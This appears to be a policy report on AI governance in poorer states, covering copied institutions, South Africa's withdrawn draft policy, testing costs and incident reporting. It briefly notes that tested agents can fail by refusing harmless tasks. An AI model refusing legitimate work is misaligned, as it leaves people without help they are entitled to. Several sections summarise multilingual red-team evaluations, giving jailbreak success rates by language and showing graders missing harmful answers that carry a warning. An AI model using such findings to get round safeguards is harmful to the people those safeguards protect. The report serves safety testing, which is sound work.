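A government can pass an AI law, open an office and publish its phone number without employing anyone who can deal with a nurse's report of a mistranslated prescription. Something similar happened in Solomon Islands, where a foreign assistance mission spent millions of dollars on a modern courthouse and jail after violence in the early 2000s. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) reports that judges used the courthouse twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing and magistrates seldom visited.

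### Imitation of form

A state can adopt the laws and offices of a working system without performing its function. Pritchett and colleagues call this isomorphic mimicry. The term comes from biology, where an edible butterfly may survive because it looks like one that birds avoid.

They trace the problem to how public agencies earn support, which can come from showing results or from resembling admired agencies elsewhere. A new regulator's results may take years and are hard to measure, whereas anyone can see that a country has passed the recommended law. Donors add to the problem when they judge success by money spent, people trained and reforms adopted. Following the international template is then less risky for officials than trying an unfamiliar solution. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock argue in other work that governments have less reason to improve their performance when they receive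 money and legitimacy without evidence that it has improved.

Donors and governments then often expect the new agency to do everything done by the agency it was modelled on, which Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing. When the new agency fails, they respond with a better policy, more training, more money or a separate project that a donor runs. The project may succeed while the agency stays as weak as before. A state is in a capability trap if its ability to carry out its own policies barely improves over decades of such reform.

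A government can adopt reforms without its institutions working as intended. In 1996 researchers found that 48 percent of teachers were absent from rural schools in the Indian states they surveyed. A national programme for basic education began in 2001 and paid for buildings, teachers and training, and enrolment rose. When the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48 percent. In Mozambique, an international assessment of public finances gave an average grade of B for changes to laws and procedures, but C for what officials did in practice.

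Pritchett and colleagues accept copying where the technical solution is the same everywhere. They want every country to have effective, cheap vaccines, for example. But they expect copying to fail where many officials have to use judgement in their dealings with the public. By that reasoning, a ministry could safely copy the OECD's incident form, but it couldn't safely copy the work of finding out why a hospital's chatbot made a mistake.

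### How strong the evidence for a trap is

Pritchett and colleagues estimate how long weak states would need to reach Singapore's level of capability. They divide a country's progress on an index by the years since its independence and assume that it continues at the same rate. On one index, where Somalia scored 1 and Singapore 10, Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008. It had gained at most 1.5 points in 60 years, or 0.025 a year. At that rate, the remaining 7.5 points would take 300 years. Across three indices, the average for the 15 weakest states was 672 years.

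These figures illustrate slow progress but are poor forecasts. Haiti would need 583 years on one index and 4,080 on another. A country that stagnated for 40 years and then improved quickly would also look hopeless until late in the process. Nor does a low score show why a state is weak, which may be because of war or poverty rather than because donors rewarded it for the wrong things.

In *Of institutions and butterflies* (2013), Krause objects that governments copy one another all the time, often successfully. In the late nineteenth century, Japan modelled its postal system on Britain's, its police on France's and its army on Prussia's, then adapted them. Sweden and Chile also borrowed ideas for budget reforms in the 1990s. He adds that a government may sensibly adopt a law it does not intend to use if doing so brings cheap loans or debt relief.

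He thinks copying does real damage when a government is too fragmented to adapt what it copies, and foreign consultants in effect plan the reform for it. A study of eight post-conflict countries found that seven had tried to introduce multi-year budgets, often before they could keep to a one-year budget. Only one succeeded, and the attempts took up scarce staff. This narrows the theory, because the danger then depends on whether anyone in the country can change the imported system.

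Almost any failed reform can be made to fit the imitation theory. But it would count against the theory if states that adopted rules mainly to please outsiders later made them work about as fast as states that wanted the rules themselves, or if states did no better when donors rewarded results instead of new laws. If weak offices began to work as soon as someone paid for staff, while the rewards stayed the same, the problem would be a lack of resources rather than imitation.

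### Health rules with a missed deadline

The International Health Regulations offer a clear test because they set a deadline. They bind 196 countries, and the current version took effect in June 2007. Governments had five years to build core capacities, including disease surveillance, laboratories and emergency response. By late 2014, more than two years after the deadline, 64 countries had told WHO that they had these capacities, 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not reported their status. Ebola spread in Guinea for about three months before anyone identified it in March 2014.

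Governments also score their own capacities every year. In 2019 African governments gave themselves about 45 out of 100 on average, compared with a little over 60 worldwide. These low scores suggest that they were not using the regulations to hide weak capacities.

After the Ebola epidemic, WHO introduced voluntary evaluations in which foreign and national experts grade a country on 48 indicators. By March 2019 they had evaluated 40 African countries, and none had all the required capacities. Fewer than one in ten had a national plan covering several kinds of health emergency. Studies comparing these grades with governments' self-assessments have generally found that governments rate themselves higher, although countries that score low on one tend to score low on the other.

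Signing the regulations did not produce working health systems within five years, or even ten. The theory could explain this, but so could the simpler fact that the regulations created expensive duties and no fund to pay for them.

When a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos in July 2014, Nigerian officials used the staff and emergency centre of the polio campaign and stopped the outbreak after 20 cases and eight deaths. The system worked because people had already used it for another disease. Nigeria's Centre for Disease Control also operated for years before parliament passed a law establishing it in 2018. Outside evaluators scored the country's capacity to handle health emergencies at 39 percent in 2017 and 54 percent in 2023. The scoring tool changed in between, but the gain suggests that countries with weak institutions are not permanently stuck with them.

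Outside evaluators can also mistake an institution's formal features for evidence that it works. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, compiled by independent researchers, ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness, but more than a million Americans then died of COVID-19.

### Money laundering and the cost of compliance

Assessments of countries' controls on money laundering allow a more direct comparison between the rules and institutions a country has and how well they work. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets 40 recommendations, and assessors from other countries check whether each country follows them. Since 2013 the assessors have given one set of grades for laws and institutions and another for 11 results, such as whether the authorities investigate money laundering and confiscate the proceeds.

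In 2022 FATF reported that countries had satisfactory laws and institutions for 76 percent of its requirements, up from 36 percent in 2012. Countries were much less effective at putting these requirements into practice. For example, 52 percent had the laws needed to find out who really owns a company, but only 9 percent did so effectively. Delay probably explains part of this gap, since countries must pass a law before they can enforce it.

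International standards require firms that set up companies to identify their clients. In an experiment, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to some 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for none. Firms in poorer countries followed the rule more often than firms in rich ones, and firms in tax havens followed it most often.

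Lack of money can't explain that result. Tax havens had been under strong pressure to reform, while few outsiders could put the same pressure on the United States. Foreign pressure may therefore change behaviour as well as laws, at least when the task is as simple as asking for a passport.

FATF can also make countries show results. In February 2023 it put South Africa on its "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring, and it removed the country in October 2025 after the government completed 22 agreed actions. These included more investigations and prosecutions of serious money laundering. South Africa has a large banking sector and experienced prosecutors, though, so a poorer state might not have managed this in under three years.

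The pressure can hurt people the rules were not meant to target. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Banks that fear fines sometimes drop whole groups of customers instead of assessing each one. In 2013 Barclays announced that it would close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, the largest serving Somalia, where families received more than $1 billion a year from relatives abroad. Banks also left poor markets for other reasons, such as low profits, so the rules explain only part of the withdrawal.

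Strict AI rules could have a similar effect. If a ministry made hospitals liable for every chatbot error but gave them no means of checking for errors, cautious hospitals might switch off a translation tool even though it was safer than having no interpreter. Those hospitals would formally comply with the rules, but some patients would be worse off.

### Data protection laws in Africa

African data protection laws are the closest precedent for AI legislation, because governments adopted many of them under the influence of European rules and often made a new authority responsible for enforcement. By early 2024 about 36 of Africa's 54 countries had such a law, though several had no working authority to enforce it. The time between adopting a rule and issuing a fine varied widely.

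| Country | Rule adopted | Enforcement body at work | First fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seychelles | 2003 | None under this law | None under this law |
| South Africa | 2013 | 2016 | 2023 |
| Kenya | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
| Nigeria | 2019 | Already existed | 2021 |

Seychelles never brought its 2003 data protection law into force, and replaced it 20 years later. South Africa's regulator began work in 2016, but companies and public bodies did not have to comply with most of the law until July 2021. The regulator issued its first fine, of 5 million rand, against the justice ministry after a cyberattack. Kenya fined the local business of the phone maker Oppo two years after the country's data commissioner took office. Nigeria's technology agency issued its rules as a regulation and fined a payments company two years later, well before parliament passed a full law in 2023.

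Four countries are too few to establish a pattern, and a fine doesn't prove that people's data are safer. But Kenya and South Africa are evidence against the strong version of the theory. Both took much of their law from foreign models and eventually built authorities that enforce it, in South Africa's case against the government itself. In 2018 South Africa's regulator had no usable powers, and an official judging the law then might have concluded that it existed only for show.

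The laws can also hinder safety work. Dias describes AICE Africa, a Kenyan research organisation that had to use costly encryption and training methods to assess AI without breaching data protection rules. Anonymising the data could have given equivalent protection for a fraction of the cost. A state that copies an AI law may likewise adopt a requirement its own testers cannot afford to meet.

### Laws and powers in twenty jurisdictions

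For AI, the best evidence on legal form is the August 2026 mapping of twenty middle-power jurisdictions. Between 8 June and 30 July, Schwab and colleagues searched official gazettes, legal databases and regulators' websites for rules on general-purpose AI. They looked for four kinds of rule: assessment of large-scale risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions, and reporting of serious incidents. They also recorded when a complete search found nothing, and asked outside experts to check each jurisdiction's results.

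One study found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Of these provisions, 22 percent were in binding law, and more than half of those belonged to the EU and Brazil. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions. Kenya had general AI provisions in all four areas, but none were binding because its bill was still in committee.

The gap between activity and legal force is widest for evaluation. Only six of 136 provisions on evaluation were in binding law, and 90 allowed organisations to assess themselves. Most provisions named a kind of test but not the result needed to pass it. Of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU had given that body power to act on its findings. Only three reporting provisions set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

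These findings are consistent with imitation of form but don't prove it. Schwab and colleagues studied documents and warn that they did not observe whether officials follow them or have the staff to do so. Whether a country has binding law also doesn't show whether companies change their behavior. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but an expert there told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, a consumer agency recommended that companies disclose when customers are talking to AI. Businesses resisted at first, but chatbots on commercial sites now identify themselves.

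Both examples depend on an agency that companies already take seriously. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI, of which only 31 had been set up for that purpose. Four of those 31 had enforcement powers, including a Kenyan office that exists only in the bill. A government that gives the job to a new AI office may therefore be passing over an agency that companies already obey for one that lacks enforcement powers.

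The results also don't represent the world's poorest states, because the sample includes Kenya, Nigeria and India but no low-income country. Schwab and colleagues chose jurisdictions partly for their influence and for the languages the researchers could read, and they caution against generalising. The mapping can't show whether poorer states have even fewer binding rules or have passed imported laws that nobody enforces.

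### Evidence of implementation in 135 countries

The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI covers many more countries and assesses whether governments have acted on their frameworks. One local expert in each of 135 countries collected evidence for the period from November 2023 to September 2025, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The index covers human rights, public services, labour and other subjects as well as safety.

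Where a country had an active framework on a topic, the experts found evidence of implementation in 55 percent of cases worldwide and 45 percent in the Global South. The average number of topics covered by Global South governments' frameworks has risen from 2.5 to 4.7 since the first edition, but 78 percent of the frameworks the experts recorded there were non-binding, compared with 42 percent in the Global North.

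Much of the 45 percent may also reflect formal steps rather than working institutions. The index counts institutions, budgets, consultations and monitoring systems as signs of implementation, so a government could score well for an office that never handles a case. On the other hand, the experts may have missed work that officials did not publish, and some frameworks were too new to have had much effect.

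Implementation in Africa varies widely by subject. The Global Center on AI Governance found evidence of implementation for 65.5 percent of African frameworks on labour and skills, but only 20.5 percent of those on ethics and sustainability. The same governments, with the same general shortage of money and staff, were about three times as likely to act on the first group as on the second. They may have cared more about skills, but training courses are also easier to organise than oversight, and donors like to pay for them.

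Countries do not always need a framework before they act. Seventy-one countries had a framework on AI literacy, but 106 showed some activity in teaching it, so at least 35 were active without a framework.

### South Africa's draft policy

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft AI policy for public comment, and the government published it on 10 April 2026. The news site News24 then found that some of the draft's academic sources did not exist. Communications minister Solly Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that he thought someone had most likely included AI-generated citations without checking them.

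At least six of the 67 references in South Africa's draft AI policy were false. *South Africa Appoints Independent Panel to Rebuild Draft AI Policy* adds that the draft proposed seven new institutions, including a national AI commission, an ethics board, an insurance fund and a safety institute. Each would have needed staff, money and probably legislation. The country's data protection regulator took a long time to issue its first fine, so it seems unlikely that the government could have made seven new bodies work at once.

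The reference list was a small example of imitation of form, because it made the draft look well researched. Malatsi told an interviewer in September that his office had closely examined the substance but not the bibliography (*'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*). He had assumed that officials would declare any use of AI. The false references do not show that the proposals were bad, and Malatsi said that much of the content had not faced significant challenge.

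South Africa had people who could have found the mistake, but the ministry did not use their skills. The Citizen's *AI policy collapse forces reset* reports that journal editors confirmed the mistake when News24 asked, and that seven specialists in AI, law and security agreed to review the policy without pay. A poorer state with fewer journalists and academics might have adopted the same draft without anyone noticing the mistake.

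South Africa's response was more impressive than its draft AI policy. The government withdrew the draft after 16 days, suspended two officials during an investigation and answered questions in parliament. The ministry also promised an internal policy on the use of AI. But the new draft has been delayed. Zawya's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* gives November 2026 as the original date for sending it to the cabinet, and by September Malatsi was aiming for the end of March 2027.

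The World Bank left South Africa off its map of countries with national AI strategies because of the withdrawal. The omission is accurate, but it illustrates the incentive Pritchett and colleagues describe, because the country would have stayed on the map if nobody had checked the references.

### What is missing

An AI office may fail because it lacks skills, money or legal authority, or because the government doesn't want it to succeed. These explanations are easy to confuse. An empty post could mean that no candidate had the right training, that the salary was too low, or that a minister preferred to leave it empty.

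Funding differs greatly between countries. Dias puts the 2025 budget of Canada's safety institute at $36.5 million and the EU's at $51 million. Canada's budget comes to almost 90 US cents per resident, while India's $2 million for trust and safety comes to about a seventh of a cent. The two budgets cover different categories of spending, and a dollar pays for more of an Indian tester's time, so the real gap is probably smaller.

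A small budget can still pay for some testing. Dias cites a Stanford project that tested 30 models on 42 kinds of task. Access to the closed models cost $38,001, and running the open ones took about 19,500 hours of processing time. India's allocation would cover that access fee more than 50 times, although staff and processing would cost extra. But a large budget does not bring legal authority. Britain's well-funded institute tests only the models that companies choose to submit.

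To find out what an office lacks, an observer could look for different signs.

| Possible cause | What it would look like | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Funded posts stay empty, or outside experts find serious mistakes in finished work | Lend the office experienced staff and see whether its decisions improve |
| Money | Capable staff wait for translators, travel or computing time | Pay for these for a year and count completed investigations |
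| Legal authority | Hospitals and suppliers refuse requests, and the office cannot compel them | Compare their replies before and after the office gains the power |
| Political will | The office has staff, money and powers but never uses them against ministries or well-connected companies | Watch what the government does after the first embarrassing case |

If local hospitals obey an order and a foreign developer ignores it, the state has authority but lacks leverage.

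The shortages differed between cases. Seychelles could have brought its data protection law into force without hiring any AI experts, so a lack of political will was probably part of the problem, though officials may also have worried about the cost of a data protection authority. The evaluation institutes in richer states mostly lack authority. Many African health systems lacked money and staff, and Nigeria's improvement suggests that these can grow when people have a system to practise on. South Africa's ministry didn't check its own work.

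Much of this evidence compares countries that differ in many ways. A donor could produce stronger evidence by choosing several similar ministries, paying some to adopt a framework and paying the others the same amount for resolving cases. The theory of imitation would gain support if, after three years, the first group had better documents and the second had fixed more chatbots, but it would be much weaker if both groups handled complaints equally well.

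A cheaper test would use the same method as the experiment with company agents. Researchers could have nurses at several hospitals, with the hospitals' consent, report a staged AI mistranslation to the new AI office, then record whether anyone answered, understood the danger and called the supplier. The test would take a few weeks and show more about how well the office works than another count of AI laws.

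## Whether safety tests done abroad hold at home

An AI office that can investigate a prescription mistranslated by a chatbot still needs evidence of how the chatbot behaves, and most of that evidence comes from tests in a few rich countries, largely in English. Portability is the degree to which a test result obtained in one setting holds in another. A ministry may be legally entitled to rely on a foreign assessment, but doing so could endanger patients if the result does not hold in its own hospitals.

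### What should carry over

Findings about dangerous capabilities should carry over best, because a criminal anywhere can use the model in whichever language it works best in. A finding that the model lacks an ability is less reliable, because the testers may have missed it.

A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language, and one that translates well into French may translate badly into Tigrinya. A patient who speaks only Tigrinya cannot switch to another language. Tests for bias also depend on the testers' own society, since testers look for the prejudices they know.

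Other failures come mostly from the setting in which a model is used. Ireri and colleagues warn of a "framing trap", in which evaluators test a model's answers but ignore the people, equipment and institutions around it. Fewer than half of Africans have electricity that works all or most of the time, and a failure in one service can spread to others. A chatbot that translates perfectly in a London laboratory could still leave a doctor without an interpreter when the power fails. Only about 1 percent of the world's health data comes from African countries, so a medical model that is accurate for the patients in its test data can also be wrong about patients in an African hospital.

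The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to imitate real use as far as is practical, including conversation style and task difficulty. Singapore's institute, whose advice AISI summarises, recommends testing the whole system in a realistic environment as well as the model inside it. For the hospital, that means testing the supplier's chatbot with its own instructions and filters.

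### The network's test in ten languages

The best official evidence on language comes from an exercise that the evaluation network published in February 2025. It was mainly meant to improve testing methods, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full design and results.

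The institutes chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 tested jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its instructions, and 148 concerned privacy. Violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property had 100 each. Some prompts were harmless requests, included to see how the models handled them.

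People and software translated the prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore's institute then ran the tests in every language. A third model graded each answer as acceptable or not, and recorded whether the tested model had refused. An acceptable answer had to be relevant and give no help with the harm. People from the participating institutes also graded the answers, and their grades overrode the grading model's where the two differed.

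On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. Results were worst on jailbreaking prompts, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 percent.

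In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. A ministry choosing between two suppliers could therefore learn more from comparing their models in its own language than from knowing that models are, on average, slightly less safe outside English.

Results also depended on which prompts the testers translated. Canada's institute used only about 150 prompts in Cantonese and found that unacceptable answers were no more common than in English. But its set contained no jailbreaking prompts, the category with the worst results in other languages. Even a well-translated prompt could fail as a test. One asked for help copying a poem by T.S. Eliot. The graders were applying Canadian law, and the poem's copyright had already expired in Canada, so an answer that helped would have been harmless there.

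### How far to trust the grader

The automatic grader disagreed with people on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. The most common disagreement occurred when a model gave a warning but still supplied the harmful information, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning.

Detailed figures from Japan show that a grader can agree with people on most answers and still miss more than half of the unacceptable ones. On one set of 400 prompts, people judged 111 of the two models' 800 answers unacceptable. The grader caught 52 of them and missed 59, or 53 percent. It did not flag any acceptable answers. Because the grader and the people agreed on 741 of the 800 answers, or about 93 percent, an official who looked only at the overall rate of agreement might think the grader was good enough to use alone.

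Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. They graded a single run in each language, most languages had few graders, and the models tested are now old. Japan's institute also noted that the graders could see which model wrote an answer and how the automatic grader had marked it, which may have influenced their grades. The exercise is therefore good evidence that results can change with language, but weak evidence of how safe any current model is in Kiswahili.

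### Kenya's part

Kenya's institute graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. It found answers that mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the question or responded to a different one. In some, the model gave part of a dangerous answer before refusing. One answer began with the Kiswahili for "Sorry, I can't", but the automatic grader marked it as not a refusal. A tester who knew no Kiswahili would probably have missed that mistake.

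Kenya did more in a later exercise on AI agents, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information covered nine languages. Testers gave two agents simulated tools, such as a program for reading files, and two other models and human graders checked every step the agents took. Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task, which matters to a hospital because an AI interpreter that refuses too often is useless.

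*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each institute did in the network's three published exercises. It finds no record of Kenya running a model in any of them. Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks and scored them with its own methods. Canada has no recorded runs either, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation. The documents do not show whether either country wanted to run models. But a country that only grades answers cannot repeat the test when a new model comes out.

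Adan and colleagues also report that the automatic graders in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In the earlier exercise, Kiswahili was among the four languages in which people and the grader disagreed least. The graders and tasks differed between the two exercises, so an automatic grader that is reliable in one Kiswahili test may not be reliable in another.

### Other evidence from low-resource languages

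*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small experiment that found a clear gap in safety between English and five other languages. Researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, with 75 harmful requests in each language. The model gave no unsafe answers in English.

| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0% |
| Tagalog | 5 | 6.7% |
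| Hindi | 7 | 9.3% |
| Yoruba | 7 | 9.3% |
| Bengali | 8 | 10.7% |
| Swahili | 8 | 10.7% |

In all, 35 of the 375 answers in other languages (9.3 percent) were unsafe. The researchers think the gap is smaller than one found in GPT-4 in 2023, and they attribute the difference to more safety training in other languages. However, they used software both to translate the requests and to grade the answers. If their grader missed unsafe answers as often as the one in the Japanese test, the true rates would be higher.

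They also tried 25 requests for copyrighted material but left them out, because the results depended on the model's ability rather than its safety. A model that writes poor Yoruba may look safe because it can't produce the text. It could do worse on safety tests as its Yoruba improves, which is another reason to repeat local tests after an update.

India's government got a more reassuring result from a much smaller sample. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, describes tests built on Inspect, the free British software. The ministry tested five open models on a single graphics processor. All five, including Llama 3.1 8B, refused every harmful request in the multilingual safety test, but each model received only five requests. A model that gave unsafe answers to 9 percent of requests would still pass such a test about 60 percent of the time.

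The ministry calls these results preliminary and recommends at least 50 samples for each task. Its factual test had only about five questions in each language, and Llama scored zero in English and 60 percent in Gujarati, which is very unlikely to reflect its real abilities. Even with so few questions, the models differed clearly on India's digital identity, payment and translation services. Two models handled all five questions correctly, while another managed only one. These questions included requests for help with identity fraud, which a model should refuse, and ordinary questions about how to enrol, which it should answer. The ministry had to write this test itself because no foreign test covered those services.

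Translating a foreign test can also distort its results. Adan and colleagues describe AfroBench, an African-led project that measures models' abilities in 64 African languages. Many of its tasks come from English datasets, so a low score may reflect an awkward translation as well as a weak model.

### Adding caste to an American bias test

India is also the best example of the work involved in adapting a test. The original, BBQ, tests models for prejudices common in the United States. Each question describes two people and asks which of them did something or has some trait. In half the cases the description does not contain the answer, so the model should reply that it cannot tell. A model that keeps choosing the person who fits a stereotype is biased.

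Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *BharatBBQ*, describe step by step how they adapted it to cover caste and other Indian prejudices.

1. They collected stereotypes through an online form, which brought 241 responses from across India, and from earlier research. They kept a stereotype from the form only if at least three people had mentioned it, then searched news and research for evidence that it was common. This left 307.
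2. They checked each American question template, a scenario with blanks for the people involved. They removed 16 that did not suit India, changed 20 and kept 164 as they were. One change replaced an American supermarket with an Indian one.
3. They wrote 139 new templates, including 25 on caste and 41 on region. Some use surnames, because an Indian surname often reveals a person's caste.
4. Two people who knew Indian society reviewed every new template separately. Both had to approve it, and the researchers discussed any disagreement.
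5. The researchers filled in the blanks to produce 49,108 questions in English.
6. Software translated these into seven Indian languages and then back into English. Where the meaning had changed too much, a speaker of the language corrected the translation.
7. Two people for each language rated a sample of 200 translated sentences for meaning and fluency, and gave reasons for their ratings.
8. The researchers devised a new score to distinguish a stereotype from a simple preference for one word, and tested five families of models.

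The work needed 23 reviewers, correctors and raters, or fewer if some people did more than one job. The last check alone required 2,800 sentence ratings, or about 93 hours of work at two minutes each. Borrowing from the American test saved much of the writing, since about half of the finished templates came from it unchanged, but every template on caste was new.

The adapted test gave different results. When the description did not contain the answer, Gemma chose the stereotyped person more often than the other, by 2.5 questions in 100 in English and 15 in 100 in Bengali. Sarvam, an Indian model, showed almost no bias on the American questions of this kind but showed bias on the Indian ones. Tomar and colleagues suspect that its training data may have included the American test.

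Llama showed more bias on the Indian test than on the American one in some cases and less in others. Its bias score for disability rose from 0.11 on the American test to 0.33 on the Indian one when the description contained the answer. Its score for age fell from 0.55 to slightly below zero when the description did not contain the answer. An official therefore could not estimate bias in India by adding a fixed amount to an American score, and would need results from Indian questions.

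### What a modest national test costs

Cost is a common reason for not running local tests, but one published estimate of it is far too high. Companies charge for access to their models by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Ireri and colleagues wrote that a project needing 50 million tokens could cost $6,000 a month, based on a price of $10 per million output tokens, which they gave as a minimum for leading models in early 2026. At that price, 50 million tokens cost $500. A year of such tests, at $500 a month, would cost $6,000, which may explain the mistake.

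The six officials can estimate their bill by multiplying together the number of prompts, languages, repeats and models, the tokens per answer, and the price per token. Suppose they compare two chatbots using 500 prompts, each in English and three local languages, and ask everything three times because answers vary. That produces 12,000 answers. The estimate below assumes 1,000 tokens for each question and answer and 2,000 for grading it, at $10 per million tokens. It also assumes that language work is paid at $10 an hour and an official at $1,500 a month.

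| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 12,000 × 1,000 tokens = 12 million tokens | $120 |
| Automatic grading | 12,000 × 2,000 tokens = 24 million tokens | $240 |
| Checking translated prompts | 500 prompts × 3 languages × 5 minutes = 125 hours | $1,250 |
| Human grading of one run in the local languages | 3,000 answers × 2 people × 3 minutes = 300 hours | $3,000 |
| Preparation and analysis | One official for three months | $4,500 |
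| Total | | $9,110 |

Tokens make up 4 percent of the total cost. Each extra dollar in the price per million tokens would add $36. A model that reasons at length before answering uses more tokens, but ten times as many would raise the total to $12,350, most of it still for people's time. Another local language would cost about $1,500, including $90 for tokens. Wages vary widely, and doctors or nurses would cost more than the graders assumed here.

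Repeating an existing test is cheaper still. The network has published the prompts from its multilingual exercise. At the same rates, running a full set of 699 prompts in one language once on one commercial model and grading the answers automatically would cost about $21. A person would need about 35 hours to grade them. The price of tokens is therefore unlikely to prevent Kenya from testing newer models in Kiswahili.

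Testing open-weight models requires hardware instead. Ireri and colleagues estimate that a suitable computer for a medium-sized model costs $4,500 to $9,000, and a cluster for the largest costs $40,000 to $300,000 or more. Some African projects have managed with much less. Adan and colleagues report that Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of processing on high-end chips for a speech recognition study. Testers can also compress a large model to fit a cheaper machine, but compression may change its behaviour, so the result might not hold for the full model the hospital uses.

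Paying to repeat the tests next year is the larger difficulty. The supplier may change the chatbot several times before then. The ministry could reuse its translated prompts, but it would still have to pay for new answers and for someone to grade them. All twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied depended on temporary grants, credits or partnerships.

### How tiered testing saves money

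In tiered testing, evaluators start with cheap tests and pay for better ones only where the first results justify it. Ireri and colleagues suggest having small models do most of the work and pass difficult cases to expensive ones. The ministry would save the most by using fewer hours of human grading.

In the Japanese results, if people had read only the 52 answers that the automatic grader marked as unacceptable, they would have avoided 94 percent of the reading but missed 59 harmful answers. If they had also read a random tenth of the answers the grader accepted, about 75 more, they could have expected to find about six harmful ones. That would have been enough to show, after reading 127 answers instead of 800, that the grader was unreliable and that they should read the rest.

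The ministry should take a separate sample for each language, because a grader that works in English may fail in Tigrinya.

Testing in English first can miss problems in other languages, though it is easier because the prompts already exist and everyone on the team can read the answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers in English, so a team that tested other languages only after finding a problem in English would have missed all 35 unsafe answers in the other languages. In the network's multilingual exercise, Korea's institute found 127 cases in which a jailbreaking prompt had different results in Korean and English. The prompt succeeded only in Korean in 98 cases and only in English in 29. A ministry that can pay to test in only one language should usually choose the one its patients speak.

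A small first test is more useful for rejecting a chatbot than for approving one. A single dangerous error in a trial of 50 prescriptions would be enough to reject it, but a chatbot that gets one prescription in 17 wrong would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 50 right. To rule out an error rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the ministry would need about 300 prescriptions without a mistake, and those prescriptions would have to resemble the hospital's real ones.

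The French institute's advice to decide first what a result would change can help a ministry choose the size of its test. According to AISI's summary, the institute also wants evaluators to report the limits of their tests. If nurses will check every dosage, 50 prescriptions may be enough to decide whether to start a trial. If the hospital plans to dismiss its interpreters, the ministry needs the larger test and should report what it left out, such as handwritten notes or night shifts.

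### Which tests to borrow

| Question | Can the ministry use a foreign result? | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model help someone attack a computer system or build a weapon? | Yes, if the version is the same | Work out what such an attack would do to local services |
| Can training make a model pursue the wrong goal? | Largely | Watch for unexpected behaviour in local use |
| Does the model refuse dangerous requests? | Only in the languages tested | Run or commission a test in each main local language |
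| Is it biased? | In part | Add local groups and stereotypes |
| Does it translate prescriptions correctly? | Only for the same languages and a very similar system | Test the hospital's chatbot on typical prescriptions |
| Are patients safe when it fails? | No | Practise with the chatbot switched off and on an understaffed shift |

The ministry can do the last two itself, with help from nurses who speak the patients' languages. Neither requires the developer's permission or a data centre. A practice session on the ward also covers dangers that testing the model alone would miss, such as a nurse having nobody to call.

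Testing refusals and bias takes more specialised work, so the ministry would do better to commission it from a university or share it with neighbouring countries. A Kiswahili test run in Kenya should be useful in Tanzania, though Tanzanian officials would have to check any prompt that depends on Kenyan law or names Kenyan groups. Bias tests need the most adaptation. A first version could cover only the groups that local hospitals are most likely to treat badly, which would take far less work than India's 323 templates.

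The ministry should keep some of its prompts private, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, because a developer could accidentally train on a published test. If the supplier trained its next version on the 50 prescriptions, a perfect score would not show that it could translate other prescriptions.

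## Whether incident reporting can work with weak institutions

Test prescriptions can't cover every mistake a chatbot can make on a ward, so the ministry also needs to hear about failures once a system is in use. Very few African failures become public. Africa has roughly 18 percent of the world's population, but Iradukunda reports that between February 2020 and July 2026 African incidents averaged about 1.3 percent of those in the OECD's monitor and 4.2 percent of those in the AI Incident Database.

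### What the African share measures

People in the poorest countries use AI less, which probably explains part of the gap. But the two collections' shares for the same continent differ threefold, so how each one finds incidents must matter too. The OECD's monitor uses software to pick incidents out of the news. The AI Incident Database takes public submissions, and its staff also search regional sources, including African news outlets and fact-checkers.

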